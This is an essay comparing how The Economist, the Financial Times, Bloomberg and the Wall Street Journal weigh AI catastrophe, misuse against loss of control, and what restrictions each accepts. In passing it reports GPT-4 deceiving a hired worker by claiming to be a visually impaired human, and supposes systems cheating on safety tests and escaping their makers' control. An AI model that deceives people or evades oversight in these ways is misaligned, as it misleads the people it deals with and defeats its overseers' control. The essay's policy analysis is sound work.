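An editor who argues that a restriction is too burdensome has to weigh that burden against the harm the restriction might prevent. When that harm is a catastrophe, an editorial can show three levels of concern. At the first, editors mention the risk, even if only to report what other people fear. At the second, they treat it as credible by writing in their own voice that it could happen. At the third, they back a measure that would reduce the risk even though it means giving up something they value, such as growth or an early release.

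A paper's support for a rule doesn't show that it would sacrifice anything to prevent catastrophe if it wants the rule for other reasons. The Economist called for disclosure and inspections in an April 2023 leader, which ran beside its longer article *How generative models could go wrong* (2023). But the leader said regulation was needed "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", so those rules don't count as a sacrifice to prevent extinction. The CERN-like research body it proposed does count, because it would have watched for existential risk at public expense, though it wouldn't have delayed any model.

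Misuse and loss of control need separate grades because they call for different remedies. Restricting who can use a model helps against terrorists, who have to get hold of it first. But a system could escape its makers' control inside the laboratory, before anyone has applied to sell it.

| Paper | Misuse: cyberattack, biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, 2023 | Credible but speculative; pays for research only | Credible but speculative; pays for research only |
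| The Economist, 2026 | Accepts a delay before release | Credible in July's cover leader; no known cost accepted |
| Financial Times | Accepts testing before release | Not established |
| Bloomberg | Credible since Mythos; praises a company for accepting a cost | Named in 2023, then dropped |
| The Wall Street Journal | No editorial found | Named, with doubts about motive, in a newsletter summary |

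Some of these grades are judgement calls. Bloomberg's editors approved when Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, but they are not known to have supported forcing a less willing company to do the same. The Financial Times board's grade is based on its support in May 2026 for a voluntary testing scheme, which is a small burden.

No editorial board is known to have accepted more than spending on research to prevent loss of control, while two have accepted delays or tests to prevent misuse. Mythos's skill at finding flaws in real software probably explains much of the difference, because it made the danger of hacking hard to dismiss as guesswork. Even people who wanted little regulation took that danger seriously. Three days after The Economist rejected laissez-faire in an April 2026 leader, the Foundation for American Innovation published a commentary whose title nearly repeats that rejection,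 *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026).

Biological weapons rank somewhere between hacking and loss of control. Bridget Williams, who ran a study on the risk of a man-made epidemic, says in *Artificially incautious* that people worry about biological risks partly because they seem "more accessible" than other dangers. A terrorist with instructions for a nuclear bomb, for example, would also need uranium or plutonium, which governments guard. But in July The Economist still treated AI help for bioterrorists as a future danger and hacking as a present one.

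### Krueger's complaint about the missing word

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who works on making AI robust and responsible, objected to The Economist's April leader on Mythos. The paper printed his letter on 2 May 2026 in *AI and the associated risks are challenging policymakers to develop regulations quickly*. He praised the leader's account of AI policy but asked why it had not mentioned extinction, a risk the paper had already acknowledged. He thought the phrase "AI-induced chaos" was a euphemism for people possibly losing control of AI entirely.

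Krueger is right that The Economist's leader never mentions extinction. It mentions hacking, biosecurity hazards and industrial-scale scams, and says that the stakes are high "if things go wrong". He is also right about the paper's past. In 2023 the editors cited a survey question about human extinction and wrote that such scenarios "should not be dismissed". His letter leaves out how much the editors doubted such scenarios, both then and in 2024.

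The charge of euphemism is weaker. The full phrase is "malevolent AI-induced chaos", and the editors feared that doing nothing would leave America vulnerable to it. The phrase follows a passage on software flaws in banks and hospitals, so it more naturally refers to attacks by criminals or hostile states. If so, in April the editors left out loss of control rather than disguising it.

Krueger also wrote that most experts put the chance of extinction "or some other catastrophe" at 5-10%. The survey that The Economist cited in 2023 doesn't show that, because most of the researchers chose either zero or at least 10%, though the median answer was 5%.

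The paper's 2023 science article also reported a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock that compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median expert put it at 3.9%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The Economist suggested that people who think AI dangerous may be more likely to go into the field, and that forecasters are better at telling small probabilities apart.

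An editor who prefers the superforecasters should therefore cut the experts' estimate by about nine-tenths. But 0.38% of eight billion people is still about 30 million expected deaths. A measure that removed even a modest share of that risk would justify considerable sacrifice. The editorial's argument that experts overstate the danger doesn't settle whether any measure would reduce it that much.

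A better point in Krueger's letter is that Anthropic was handing AI research and development over to systems like Mythos. Three years earlier, the science article had identified such self-improvement as the likely route to the most extreme risks. The economist Matt Clancy had objected that only full automation would trigger it, because any part left to humans would slow the rest. Human work would limit the speedup, but if AI did 99% of the work instantly, research could still go up to 100 times as fast. By 2026 an editor who wanted to discuss loss of control could have started with the laboratories' own plans instead of the surveys.

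There is a reasonable case for leaving extinction out. The editorial was meant to show that America could no longer leave AI companies alone, and a model that threatened hospitals was enough to show that. A reader who accepts the evidence on hacking might stop trusting the article if it also included an extinction forecast, because forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of ten. Editors also have limited space, and the news that week was about software.

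That case supports the editors' account of the danger better than it supports their remedy, which relied on checks before wide sale. Such checks make sense for hacking, where most of the harm comes after release, but they would come too late if a company lost control of a model it was using to build the next one. The editors didn't have to agree with Krueger about the odds, but by leaving out loss of control they avoided asking whether their scheme would address it.

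### The Financial Times' signed writers

The Financial Times had printed a much more alarmed article in April 2023, under the byline of Hogarth (2023). He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had signed the open letter calling for a pause. He used "God-like AI" to mean a system that learns and develops without supervision and can transform the world around it, and he thought it might destroy the human race. Two months later the British government put him in charge of the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

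Hogarth's main argument is that nobody knows how to check such a system before building it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Emil Konopinski and others on the Manhattan Project showed that it was almost impossible for the bomb to set fire to the atmosphere. Hogarth thought no one could do the equivalent calculation for large language models, which were still "largely in a pre-scientific period". His research in 2021 had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment at the main laboratories, including about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's.

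The comparison with 1945 explains why someone might accept a delay without believing that disaster is likely. The physicists didn't think the atmosphere would burn, but they did the calculations before the test because they could not have repeated the experiment. A sceptic can answer that they had a specific reaction to calculate, whereas "the AI might do something terrible" gives a researcher nothing to work out. Hogarth's examples don't fully answer this objection. One is a hypothetical catastrophe borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI asked to make the oceans less acidic invents a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The other is a real but trivial lie from OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was a human with poor eyesight.

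According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth urged companies to invest more in alignment, collaborate instead of competing, and accept some government oversight. He was therefore accepting a cost that would fall partly on his own investments. A piece published a month later, probably the paper's own editorial, was less favourable to a pause.

Martin Wolf, the paper's chief economics commentator, went further than the known editorials in June 2026. In a column reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, he called AI "definitely dangerous" and said governments should certainly try to regulate it, but expected them to fail. He wanted America and China to agree on a kind of disarmament treaty for AI. He drew partly on the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one between companies and one between countries. Ferguson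 argues that the US government leaves its companies unregulated largely because it is racing China, so the two governments must reach an agreement before there can be effective rules at home.

Wolf's advice is consistent with his pessimism. A treaty that is unlikely to succeed can be worth attempting if failed talks would do little harm, and one that binds neither side until both have signed avoids the risk of restraining America alone. The harm could still be serious if the talks succeeded and one side cheated.

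Wolf was more specific in his next column on the subject, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, in the Financial Times. He would require new AI software to pass tests before release, as medicines do, and would make owners, managers and officials face civil and criminal penalties for the damage it causes. He also cited a post in which Anthropic wrote that its own work might lead to a system that designs its successor. Wolf conceded that nobody knows how fast AI will change economies, but he thought civilisation might not survive the shocks. "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency," he wrote. In 2023, The Economist had drawn a calmer conclusion from much the same uncertainty.

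John Thornhill's argument in September was easier for a business reader to accept. *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), his column as carried by The Straits Times, warns that a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation unless the industry has stronger safeguards. Trump had proposed a president with a high IQ as a safeguard. Thornhill thought it worth paying attention when companies admitted to releasing models they could not control, and when former employees called those companies untrustworthy.

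In May, the Financial Times board had given a similar reason for testing models when it warned of a "Chernobyl moment". The argument can persuade people who care only about the industry's future, but it depends on companies losing customers and facing more regulation after an accident. That would happen if an accident killed thousands but not if it killed everybody, so a reader who fears extinction needs Hogarth's argument or Wolf's.

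Other signed articles in the paper discuss safety rules in terms of what companies and governments are likely to do. *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a Financial Times column from spring 2026, predicts that a few laboratories will make the most consequential decisions and that governments will hardly affect them. It notes that regulation came decades later or barely at all after Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and after British scientists linked cigarettes to cancer in the 1950s. The writer also thinks voters are uninterested, noting that Sam Altman had attracted a third as many Google searches in a month as the footballer Mo Salah.

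This is a forecast, and the columnist does not welcome it. It was soon out of date, since the Commerce Department imposed its controls on Anthropic that June. The historical pattern also has exceptions. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 13 years after chemists published the warning. The columnist may still be right about lasting, general rules, since the June controls were not lasting or general.

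*AI companies are just companies*, a Financial Times column also from that spring, draws a practical conclusion from a similar distrust. It argues that profit wins every time it conflicts with a company's principles, because investors will sack an executive who is too cautious. Unlike Bloomberg's editors in 2023, the columnist thinks companies have an incentive to be safe only when the law makes them pay for the harm they cause. The column calls for rules matched to specific harms, with liability like that for explosives. Liability is again better suited to a hacked hospital than to an engineered pandemic.

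Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is weak evidence against "every time", because caution may also have been profitable. The Economist pointed out that limited release lets a company charge its few customers more and save scarce computing power. We can't infer from this case what a company would do when caution is unprofitable.

Some Financial Times contributors focus on concerns other than catastrophe. *How to close AI's accountability loophole* is about harms that have already happened, such as governments using error-prone systems to deny people benefits with no human to appeal to. The signed article that called June's suspension of Mythos a gift to China put the drawbacks of restriction first.

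### Bloomberg and the Journal

Bloomberg's columnists disagree with each other more sharply than with the board. Three days before the board's editorial on the 2023 pause, Cowen argued that a slowdown would politicise AI development, damage national security and drive talent out of innovative companies while accomplishing very little. He thought that even announcing a voluntary pause would lead Congress to investigate, and that politicians could then extend the pause indefinitely. The board shared his fear about what would follow, but it thought a brief pause itself nearly harmless and was more willing than Cowen to accept drawbacks for the sake of safety.

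Parmy Olson has moved towards a tougher line on AI. In her 2025 Bloomberg Opinion column on the EU's AI Act, *Europe’s AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Full Stop*, she compared more than 45 companies that wanted to suspend the rules with the "tech bros" who had wanted to suspend AI development. She called both proposals blunt and argued that a blanket pause in the rules would not help Europe catch up with America and China. By May 2026 she wanted British-led oversight of AI, and that September she called Dario Amodei's warning much too weak.

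These columns are consistent, because someone can dislike a halt to all training and still want inspectors. But they show growing concern about loss of control. The Bloomberg board has shown no comparable change on that subject, though it took hacking seriously in its April 2026 editorial.

In a 2023 Journal column, Peggy Noonan called a six-month pause too short and gave catastrophe more weight than any known editorial in that paper. One column is too little evidence to compare the Journal's columnists with its editorial board, which is not known to have taken a position on the pause. It is also unclear whether the paper's other columnists and guest writers mostly agreed or disagreed with her.

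### Why the signed writing might be more alarmed

Signed writers at the Financial Times have argued for paying to prevent loss of control of AI, but the paper's editorial board is not known to have done so. At Bloomberg, one columnist has been more alarmed than the board and another less. Where columnists and boards differ, there are three possible explanations.

Writing by committee may soften the opinions in editorials. An editor who thinks extinction likely has to persuade colleagues who don't, and they may settle on a danger they all accept, such as hacking. Bloomberg's promise of consistent editorials also makes it harder for its board to change course than for Olson. This explanation is plausible, but nothing published about the four boards' discussions of AI confirms it. The Economist's group-written leader of 2023 did name extinction, so writing by committee cannot by itself explain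 the word's absence three years later.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of contributors explains the weight given to catastrophe, at least in guest essays. Hogarth had signed the pause letter, knew the people running the laboratories and was willing to say he was afraid, which made him an unusually good person to ask for an alarming essay. Readers wanted one, too. His essay was apparently the most read story on the paper's website, according to someone who reposted it on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. *Why Worry?*, a 2023 piece by the editors of the small magazine Asterisk, cited essays in the Financial Times and The New Yorker as evidence that the mood had changed. But the choice of guests doesn't explain the columns by Wolf and Thornhill, whom the paper employs to write regularly.

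After publication, people who share a concern also have a reason to circulate the articles that express it. The LessWrong poster who copied out Hogarth's essay from behind a paywall remarked that it gave "AI alignment positive coverage", which suggests why it seemed worth sharing. Some of the apparent gap between columns and editorials may therefore come from which columns non-subscribers get to see.

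The best-supported explanation for why editorials give catastrophe less weight is that they have to recommend a workable policy, though the evidence comes from a single issue of The Economist. In April 2023 the paper ran an editorial alongside a science article. The science article, which didn't have to tell governments what to do, discussed at length how a system might pursue a badly chosen goal, learn to cheat on safety tests or improve itself beyond human understanding. The editorial, which did have to, spent two paragraphs on extreme risk before turning to rules on bias, privacy and intellectual property. It also rejected a pause, partly on the grounds that it would be unenforceable. The comparison is imperfect because a longer article has more room for frightening possibilities, but both pieces were unsigned and appeared in the same issue.

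Wolf's June column fits the same explanation. He could recommend a treaty and predict its failure in one article because readers don't expect a columnist to have a plan that will work. Editors can do something similar. In its April 2026 leader, The Economist criticised its own scheme and called for co-operation with China without hinting at what an agreement should contain.
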